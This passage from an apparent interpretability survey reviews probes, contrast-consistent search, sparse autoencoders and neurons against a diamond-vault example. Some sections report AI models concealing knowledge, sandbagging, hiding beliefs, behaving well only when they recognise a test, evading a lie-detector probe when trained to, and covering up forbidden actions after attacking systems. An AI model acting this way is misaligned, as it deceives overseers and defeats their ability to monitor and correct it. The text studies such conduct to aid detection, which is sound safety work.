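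Barenholtz argues that most of the extra accuracy comes from coarse sorting. Guessing the average location for each place's country would already give an R² of about 0.96. Within a country, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama 2 and 0.06 for GloVe. Among people who died in the same century, no method could put the deaths in any meaningful order. When Barenholtz left a continent out of the fitting, every method placed it less accurately than guessing the average would have. A real map or timeline should do better at these tasks.

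The associations behind the GloVe results are sometimes visible. Names of eastern places lie closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places lie closer to "ucla" and "purdue". Barenholtz found that word associations could also produce results like those behind claims about inner states. Researchers had identified emotions from a model's activations on stories whose writer was told not to name the emotion. A story that avoids the word "grief" still contains the words that usually appear near it. On similar stories, averaged word lists separated each of twelve emotions from the others with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88.

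Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack world models. Wikipedia2Vec had an advantage, since it was given the identity of each place and trained on Wikipedia, the source of the data. The largest network in the comparison was Llama 2 7B, which is now small and old. The baseline doesn't affect experiments that change activations and observe what the network does, so the Othello result still stands. The colour of an Othello disc depends on the order of the moves, which an average over moves would discard. However, Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, so success there may not extend to a language model's representation of the world.

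Diamonds and vaults often appear together in text. A probe used to check whether a diamond is still in its owner's vault could rely on that association and fail to detect that the diamond was taken from the building an hour ago.

### Looking for truth without labels

Probes need labels, and people can label only the questions they can answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to replace labels with the logical rule that the answer to a question cannot be both "yes" and "no". They expected few features in a model other than truth to follow this rule.

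Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), first turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records an activation for each. From every "Yes" activation it subtracts the average "Yes" activation, and it treats the "No" activations in the same way, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe then gives a probability p⁺ that the first text is true and p⁻ that the second is. Fitting adjusts the probe to minimise the following loss, averaged over all questions:

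L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always answers 0.5 would make this term zero, so the second term penalises unconfident answers. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. If both are 0.9, it is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. The formula doesn't indicate which of the two groups of texts is the true one. Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and reported the better score.

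CCS reached an average accuracy of 71.2 percent on ten sets of questions. The models' own answers reached 67.2 percent, after a correction for their bias towards particular answers, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but CCS still reached 83.8 percent using the model's activations.

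Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the logical rule, so the rule does little to single out truth. For example, suppose a probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question that mentions an animal, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for every other question. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, as they would be for a perfect truth detector.

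The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues checked whether training finds them. They used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and film reviews that were either positive or negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, and many of the CCS probes predicted the added word perfectly. In another version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent in the activations.

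A CCS probe could learn the opinions of a security guard who trusts the vault's screen, because those opinions are as consistent as the truth. A component trained to answer people's questions about the vault has much the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues expect that more sophisticated methods will also confuse a model's knowledge with that of a character it simulates.

Other critics questioned how much the consistency rule contributed. Scott Emmons pointed out that a standard statistical method, applied to the same pairs of texts without the CCS loss, was 97 to 98 percent as effective. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that probes with random weights averaged 75 percent on some easy sets of questions, partly because the scoring picks the better of two assignments. It also describes more than 20 probes in mutually perpendicular directions that performed about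 as well as the original, so any of them could be a candidate for the model's "beliefs". One of the inventors of CCS replied that going from 75 to 95 percent still cuts errors by a factor of five, and that the 20 probes might all sort statements in the same way. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed a repair that groups similar activations and normalises each group separately to remove prominent distractions. This could help in the banana example, but it is less clear that it would help in the Alice example.

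### How much the outputs already give away

By 2026, researchers were asking whether a probe was needed to recover an answer that a model did not give, or whether someone could have recovered it from the model's outputs.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found an apparent case of hidden knowledge. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did, and the other half contained one change of meaning, such as an added "not". The model answered YES every time, so it was right half the time. A linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, even for logical structures the probe had not been trained on.

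Villuri and colleagues then traced where the model lost the correct answer. When the model has to choose between YES and NO, it picks the one with the higher output score. The margin, which is the YES score minus the NO score, can be calculated without a probe, and it separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. But every margin was positive, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model always answered YES, just as the six recordings all scored above the cutoff. When they moved the cutoff, using a single number fitted on other logical structures, accuracy rose to 81.0 percent. Four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 81.4 percent, mostly by shifting the margins in the same way.

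In larger models, the probe had even less to add:

| Model | Accuracy of written answers | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model mainly because 113 of its responses contained neither YES nor NO. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of the knowledge was never hidden, because it was present in the output scores and the threshold applied to them was badly placed. That seems right for anyone who can see the scores, but a user who sees only the text would still have missed it.

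Some of the probe's success also had little to do with logic. A probe could still reach 0.817 with the premises deleted, presumably because a false conclusion often sounds less plausible. This shortcut mostly disappeared for conclusions that swapped two roles while keeping the same words, where the probe reached 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

They also tested the small model on an ant's path through a grid, where the wording contains no clues to the answer. On long paths the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was almost no signal to detect. On short paths, which the model could partly follow, the margin scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70. This gap is larger than any in the table, which suggests that probes may help most when a model has partly worked something out. All of these tasks were artificial, and no model had more than about 8 billion parameters.

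How much a probe seems to add depends on the output-based score it is compared with. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations for right answers and for wrong answers to 50 questions and took the difference. They scored new answers by how far the model's activations pointed in that direction. On multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, this method beat the usual output-based score, the average log-probability of the words in each answer, by up to 32 percentage points. But choosing answers by log-probability gave only 35 to 48 percent accuracy on the science questions, which left plenty of room for improvement.

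The gains were largest, at 38 to 52 points, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Armstrong and colleagues explain that log-probability favours confident answers, which tend to be wrong on these questions. But the direction did not help when a model had to write its own answers. For each trivia question, the model produced five candidate answers, and the researchers used the direction to choose one. The chosen answer was right 35.3 percent of the time, compared with 36.0 percent for the model's default answer. Picking a correct candidate whenever there was one would have scored 46.7 percent. They attribute the failure to the change in format, since the direction came from short multiple-choice answers.

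Two other studies used stronger baselines and found smaller gains. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) describes error detectors that already used model outputs. Adding activations raised their AUC by 0.0016 and 0.0040 on one task, where the detectors were already close to the ceiling, and by 0.0289 and 0.0596 on multiple-choice questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that activations from early in a model's reasoning add little when comparing answers to different questions, once the baseline includes each question's difficulty. They can still distinguish a right from a wrong answer to the same question, which difficulty cannot explain.

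The strongest evidence for hidden answers comes from models made to hide them. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) adapted a forensic technique that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto's probe compares a model's activations for the options of a multiple-choice question. When a prompt instructed eight models to answer contrary to what they knew, the probe identified the right option 70 to 87 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance and 28 to 40 percent on questions the models could not answer. It also worked on models trained to underperform. After unlearning, a procedure meant to remove knowledge from a model, the probe's accuracy dropped to its level on questions the models could not answer.

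Even here, the models' outputs were quite informative. One model hid its abilities unless the prompt contained a password. On this model, the probe distinguished answers the model was concealing from answers it didn't know with an AUC of 0.892. Tests of its behaviour alone reached 0.845, and combining the two reached 0.929.

Dingeto's result is compatible with the small gains in predicting ordinary errors. A model that follows an instruction to answer wrongly probably has to work out the right answer to avoid it, much as the vault's predictor had to register the tampering to forecast the picture. A model that makes an honest mistake may never have worked out the right answer. The vault's owner would be more interested in the first case. But Dingeto warns that a model trained specifically to evade the probe can defeat it.

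### What a model has reason to represent

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) offers an explanation for the weak results on correctness. When a model doesn't know an answer, it either declines or makes something up, and its late activations must encode that choice because the model itself makes it. Whether an answer is correct depends on how it relates to the world, which the model need not represent. In the paper's tests, using activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 points over using the prompt alone, and made them slightly worse on the most obscure questions.

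In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used probes to detect which answer a model was about to give, and that answer was not always correct. They gave Qwen3-4B simple arithmetic questions and had it write several lines before its verdict. At each point, they calculated how much more likely the model was to give one answer than the other. This preference settled, on average, 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict became visible, and probes could recover it from the activations. On one task, the model was right only 84 percent of the time, and its preference sometimes settled early on the wrong answer.

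In *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (November 2026), Dimofte, Bau and colleagues reported a similar contrast between a model's next move and its surroundings. They studied GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the models reasoned through grid mazes. To decide where in the reasoning to look, they used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. They called an activation "loud" for direction if the lens gave a high probability to words such as "left" and "up".

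For GPT-OSS-20B, linear probes identified the next of four possible moves with 80 percent accuracy at the loudest positions, compared with about 66 percent for probes trained and tested at random positions. Accuracy still rose with loudness after the group excluded every position where the model had written a direction word, along with neighbouring positions. The probes also identified whether the goal lay to the left or right, though this is closely linked to the next move.

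Probes were less successful at recovering the layout of the maze. When Dimofte and colleagues tested whether probes could identify what a particular cell contained, linear probes stayed near chance and more flexible ones did only modestly better. They regard this as inconclusive, because a linear probe cannot easily adjust what it reads to the cell in question, and they tested only one kind of environment. They also suggest that the model has little need to store the whole layout at every token, since it can retrieve that information from the prompt.

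If models generally work this way, a probe for "the diamond is on the pedestal" may fail in the vault example. The probe can succeed only if the predictor represents that fact at the layer and moment the researcher examines. A predictor that just has to predict the next image may represent the fact only briefly, or never in that form.

### From known answers to unknown ones

Even if the fact is there, the owner needs a probe that works where nobody can check it. People can label the vault's footage reliably only while the lens is clear. Suppose that one entry of the activation is 1 when the diamond is in the room, and a second is 1 when a diamond appears on the screen. All the labelled activations are then (1, 1) or (0, 0). Many probes fit these labels equally well, including these three, each with b = −2:

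| Weights | Diamond present, (1, 1) | Diamond stolen, (0, 0) | Stolen, picture over lens, (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| (0, 4) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| (2, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Only the first probe would catch the theft. Fitting that starts with both weights at zero keeps them equal, as in the third probe, because both entries receive the same correction at every step. If the network used larger numbers for the screen than for the room, fitting would give more weight to the screen. More footage with a clear lens would not help, and neither would a control task, since both entries carry real information. The fitting procedure makes the same kind of choice as the one between dictionaries A and B, but without anyone noticing.

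Researchers can study the problem by pretending not to know some of the answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) does this by training probes on easy questions and testing them on hard ones. The approach is sensible, but it depends on a measure of difficulty, and researchers have not agreed on one. Hard questions that somebody can answer may also differ in kind from questions that nobody can.

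Probes sometimes work on kinds of data they were not trained on. Villuri and colleagues' probes worked on new logical structures. The direction that Armstrong and colleagues found using science questions also improved two of their three smaller models' answers in biology, chemistry and world history. But it made all three worse at choosing natural endings for sentences, by 11 to 27 points. The directions for science, biology and TruthfulQA were mostly close to perpendicular, which suggests that these models have several separate markers of a good answer rather than a single one for truth. Zhang and colleagues found that a probe that predicts a model's upcoming answer lost accuracy when they changed only the wording of the prompt.

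Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of which were probes. When a prompt gave models a reason to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney then tested them on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which is closer to what a system's owner would face. These beliefs appeared in the models' written reasoning. The two probes and a detector based on output probabilities performed much worse on these models. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to confirm what the models believed. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs.

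## Splitting activations into parts that can be named

A probe can detect only what researchers thought to look for, and training one usually requires labelled examples. Another approach is to break activations into parts and then work out what each part represents. If this worked completely, researchers could list everything a model represents at a given moment, including things nobody was looking for.

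### Why single neurons looked unreadable

Neurons are the obvious parts to try. In a language model, these are units in a section of each layer called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each neuron computes a single number from what the layer receives, and researchers say it fires when this number is far from zero.

Many neurons seem to fire on several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) describes two results from 2023. At Anthropic, a rater scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable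 by its most generous measure.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept gets a direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap. Two neurons have room for only two perpendicular directions, but they can hold three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
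|---|---|---|
| Something covers the lens | 1 | 0 |
| A guard is in the room | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| The alarm is ringing | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A feature's reading is w·h, as for a probe, with the feature's direction as w and any negative total treated as zero. If something covers the lens and nothing else is happening, the activation is (1, 0). The totals for the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only the first feature registers. If there is also a guard in the room, the two directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the totals are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The two correct features register, but at half strength. If all three things happen at once, the directions cancel out to (0, 0), which is the same activation as when nothing is happening.

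The scheme therefore works only if the features are rarely active together. This is plausible for most concepts, because most of what a model represents is irrelevant to any particular sentence. A space with thousands of dimensions also has room for a huge number of almost perpendicular directions, so features can interfere with each other much less than they do here.

Neither neuron in the example makes sense alone. The first responds to all three features, and the second is positive when there is a guard and negative when the alarm rings. If real networks work like this, researchers have to recover the directions before they can read anything.

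### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover them. It approximates an activation h as a sum of features:

h ≈ ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a direction, which stays the same for every input. Each aᵢ is a number, zero or above, for how strongly that feature is active on the current input. There are usually many more features than entries in h. The autoencoder calculates the strengths from the activation, using aᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·h + cᵢ), where eᵢ is a list of learned weights and cᵢ is a learned constant. Training adjusts the directions, the weights and the constants to minimise a loss, averaged over a very large number of activations:

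L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of h and ĥ. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once, and λ sets its weight. Every direction has a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

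The strengths (1, 0, 0) on the three directions in the table reproduce the activation (1, 0) exactly. So do the strengths (2, 1, 1), because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first solution and 0.4 for the second, so the loss is lower for the first, which uses only the direction for something covering the lens.

The penalty also tends to make the autoencoder underestimate how active its features are. Lowering the first strength from 1 to 0.95, for example, adds 0.0025 to the error but takes 0.005 off the penalty. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reduced this problem by separating the choice of which features are active from the estimate of how active they are (*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024).

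In 2023, Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find readable features in a small one-layer model. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When the researchers forced this feature to ten times its usual maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature and that the feature has something to do with the bridge.

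### How features get names

An autoencoder represents features as numbers and doesn't name them. To describe a feature, researchers usually collect the texts on which it is most active and ask a person or another language model what the texts have in common. They can test the description by checking whether it predicts where the feature is active in new text. They can also suppress or strengthen the feature and see how the model's output changes.

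Features with similar descriptions can do different things. In one example from the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work, researchers asked a model for the colour of a sapphire and looked at three features that all seemed related to blue, judging by the words they promote. Only one affected the answer when suppressed. The researchers collected ten such groups of three to five features.

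Descriptions based on a feature's strongest activations also leave out its weaker ones. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, note that weak activations often don't seem interpretable. They suggest typing any sentence into Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, where the features that activate often lack a clear explanation. Average interpretability scores can hide this, because in a random sample of features, one that activates constantly and makes no sense counts the same as one that activates once in a million words.

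Another problem, called feature absorption, follows from the sparsity penalty. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for a covered lens and another for a picture over the lens. Whenever a picture covers the lens, both descriptions apply, but the penalty is lower if only one feature is active. Training may therefore make the picture feature represent the covering as well and leave the "covered lens" feature at zero in those cases. Someone who watched only the "covered lens" feature would then conclude that a lens with a picture over it was clear.

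### What the features leave out

The reconstruction is never perfect. The autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in Claude's activations, which leaves up to 35 percent unexplained. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 and ran the model with the reconstruction in place of the real activation. GPT-4's predictions became about as bad as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The missing part therefore affects the model's predictions, and no one can tell from the list of features what it contains.

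The features also depend on chance, because training starts from random weights. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in those starting weights. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on activations from part of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 percent of their features. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the features as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. As in the earlier problem with dictionaries, two sets of features can describe the same activations reasonably well but divide them into different parts.

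More worryingly, autoencoders find features even in networks that have learned nothing. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, and the resulting features scored about as well on automated tests of interpretability as those from trained models. One likely reason is that text itself has structure. If the word "diamond" appears in the input, a random layer will scramble it consistently, and an autoencoder can find the resulting pattern. So a feature that reliably fires on "diamond" is weak evidence that the model has learned anything about diamonds.

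In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare such findings to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard statistical methods found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes and even causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of random networks. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is. The Golden Gate Bridge feature would probably survive such a test, because a random network contains no information about the bridge.

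Finally, an autoencoder can have a feature for a concept only if the concept turned up often enough in its own training data. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude could name every London borough, but their largest autoencoder had features for only about 60 percent of them. A concept had a roughly even chance of getting its own feature if it appeared once in every N tokens, where N is the number of features that ever fire. For the largest autoencoder, N was about 12 million, so a concept that appeared once in 100 million tokens would probably be missing. Thefts that involve a picture in front of the lens may well be that rare. If the list contains no feature for them, the owner can infer very little about whether the predictor has the concept.

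### Google DeepMind's practical tests

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with the features an autoencoder finds. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore asked whether autoencoders help with a task people care about, detecting requests with harmful intent. They used Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters.

They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Many of the harmful requests included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get round a model's refusal, and the test set used jailbreaks not seen in training. It also contained harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of words in a dangerous question. They expected that a classifier limited to a few readable features would ignore quirks of the training data and so do better on new examples.

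They found the opposite. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, including on the new examples. A classifier that used the single best feature could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues suspected that the autoencoder's training data, which was general text, contained too few conversations. Training it further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

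They also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. These probes did significantly worse on the new examples, which suggests that the autoencoder left out some of the information about harmful intent.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports a similar result for settings that are hard for probes, such as scarce or mislabelled data. Autoencoder features occasionally beat other methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. Autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues discover that prompts from one of their sources had distinctive formatting, such as ending in brackets. They think they could probably have found this without autoencoders, given more time.

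Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argues that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly might not produce better classifiers, so these results count against a theory about classifiers more than against autoencoders. A commenter in the same discussion adds that the model's concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from people's. A probe trained on people's labels will find the human version, but someone who wants to predict the model would need the model's version. The Google DeepMind group replies that its view rests on several failed applications, and that a good method should beat simple alternatives more easily.

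Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable when no data can isolate what people want to detect. One example is distinguishing a model that outputs its best estimate of the correct answer from one that outputs its best estimate of what a person believes is correct. The vault probes failed for the same reason, because the labelled footage could not distinguish what was in the room from what was on the screen. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it can also learn from footage that nobody can classify. If it found one feature for the room and another for the screen, the owner could inspect both and choose.

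However, the method might not find the two separate features. The activation for a diamond in both places was (1, 1). At λ = 0.1, two separate features of strength 1 would have a total penalty of 0.2, while a single feature pointing halfway between them would have a strength of 1.41 and a penalty of 0.14. Since the diamond is nearly always in both places or in neither, using the single feature gives a lower penalty overall. Marks and colleagues had some success with a simpler case, in which they removed a classifier's reliance on gender without data that separated gender from profession. But deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, which lowered Marks's confidence that the method would work on harder cases.

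### The return to neurons

Autoencoders seemed necessary because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped find some of the classic evidence for this view and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread that evidence.

Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an older image model. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames flaws in the model's design and says weak tools made the problem look worse. When later improvements to the architecture were applied, without changing the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks saved space through superposition, the smaller versions should have packed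 more unrelated concepts together. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. For example, one neuron in a smaller network responded to many kinds of car, while a larger network had a separate neuron for each kind.

Cammarata also reinterprets the first published example of superposition, in which an image model seemed to store a car feature among neurons for dogs. Later neurons were supposed to recover the car feature, but Cammarata finds that none of them do, and knows of no second example. Other puzzling neurons began by detecting one thing and came to detect related things as well. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well think the things it detects are unrelated.

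This is a serious challenge to the classic cases, but the figure of 99 to 100 percent is for an image model. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata gives rough estimates from a preliminary audit that counts each neuron's positive and negative values separately. About 90 percent of these have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. The numbers depend on how much weak activity a researcher includes and on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

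*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence from another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron outputs in these subnetworks to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. It could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

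A loss of 2.9 percent is an average over ordinary text, so removing a computation that matters in only one document in a million would barely change it. The pseudonymous critic testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the choice of test texts is crucial because safety researchers want to explain unexpected behaviour. The critic would like to see results for gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

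Another pseudonymous reply, by inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each one, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons it has to keep for a token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9 percent. The results for the four families that don't use subnetworks were:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
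|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as model size increases. The number needed still rises, because larger models have so many more neurons. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8 percent of the neurons in the model they studied, or about 18 percent if a subnetwork that is always switched on is included. A complete reading of one token in a large model could therefore involve hundreds of thousands of names. These results don't show that the individual neurons are hard to name, and inneratom-ai has yet to test Cammarata's figure of 90 percent.

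Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a more favourable view of neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining how neurons affect the model's output as well as what text activates them. They describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron didn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

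They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons tend to have related meanings. The owner of the vault should therefore not expect to find a single neuron for "the diamond is on the pedestal", and might have to infer it from many neurons with names such as "diamond", "theft" and "camera". These names alone don't show whether the model represents a theft as having happened.

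In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons without using labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than trained classifiers. The same neurons steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. This makes neurons attractive when there are no labels or no time to train anything. But as Google DeepMind found with autoencoders, a simple classifier usually does better when people already know what they want to detect and have examples of it.

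Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, language models still have overlap in the residual stream, a running total that the layers pass along. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to this stream, multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, but its residual stream has only a few thousand entries, so the neurons' vectors have to overlap. Many probes and autoencoders read this stream. Researchers can avoid this overlap by reading neurons instead, but they then have many more values to examine.

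### Two laboratories change their aims

By the time this dispute began, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already stopped aiming for a near-complete account of how models work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) explained that such an account still felt far out of reach, while partial understanding had proved useful. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and thought it had learned little in the first half of the year, because it measured progress by how sparse and accurate the reconstructions were, and nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error meant for practical uses. The team now starts from a problem that matters for safety, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

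Their main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8 percent of cases. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed how crude the method was. Researchers found the direction by taking the difference between activations on prompts about being in a test and activations on prompts about talking to a real user. Autoencoder features worked no better. Nanda still considers autoencoders good at suggesting explanations that nobody expected, but says that simple methods work better when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

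One commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their work would be good for, and that a focus on measurable results steers people away from important discoveries. Nanda, Engels and colleagues concede that this might be true and disagree among themselves about how much undirected research to do. But they argue that researchers enjoy such research and so already do more of it than its results justify.

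Anthropic's interpretability team long had the more ambitious aim of breaking networks into interpretable components and describing how these work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so their outputs and notes may reveal less. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

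Anthropic still uses autoencoders. *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders*, by Der, Kamath and Thompson, describes how Anthropic's researchers look for active features in transcripts of worrying behaviour, such as features for distress or awareness of being tested, and then use those features to monitor other transcripts. But Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team has made better progress with tools that translate internal activity directly into text.

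## Translating activations into sentences

Probes and sparse autoencoders return numbers that a person has to interpret. A verbalizer is a language model trained to describe an activation in ordinary sentences, which makes it much easier to use. Its descriptions can also include things that nobody thought to look for. But because a language model can write fluently about anything, a verbalizer can confabulate, or produce plausible but false statements.

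### Asking questions about an activation

To train a verbalizer, researchers need activations paired with correct descriptions, but nobody has a supply of such pairs. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) made their own by putting known information in a model's prompts. For example, they told the model to imagine it was a pirate and then asked it what colour the sky was. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote questions and answers about the instruction, such as how the assistant would speak (like a pirate). The researchers then trained a copy of the model, called the decoder, to produce each answer from the recorded activations and the question.

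A decoder that received activations from the instruction could learn to pick out the word "pirate" and ignore everything else. Pan and colleagues therefore often withheld those activations and gave the decoder only the ones from the question about the sky. These still carried traces of the instruction, because the model had already processed it. In a test on hidden instructions, the decoder was 10.8 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4, which could read the user's message and the model's reply but not the activations.

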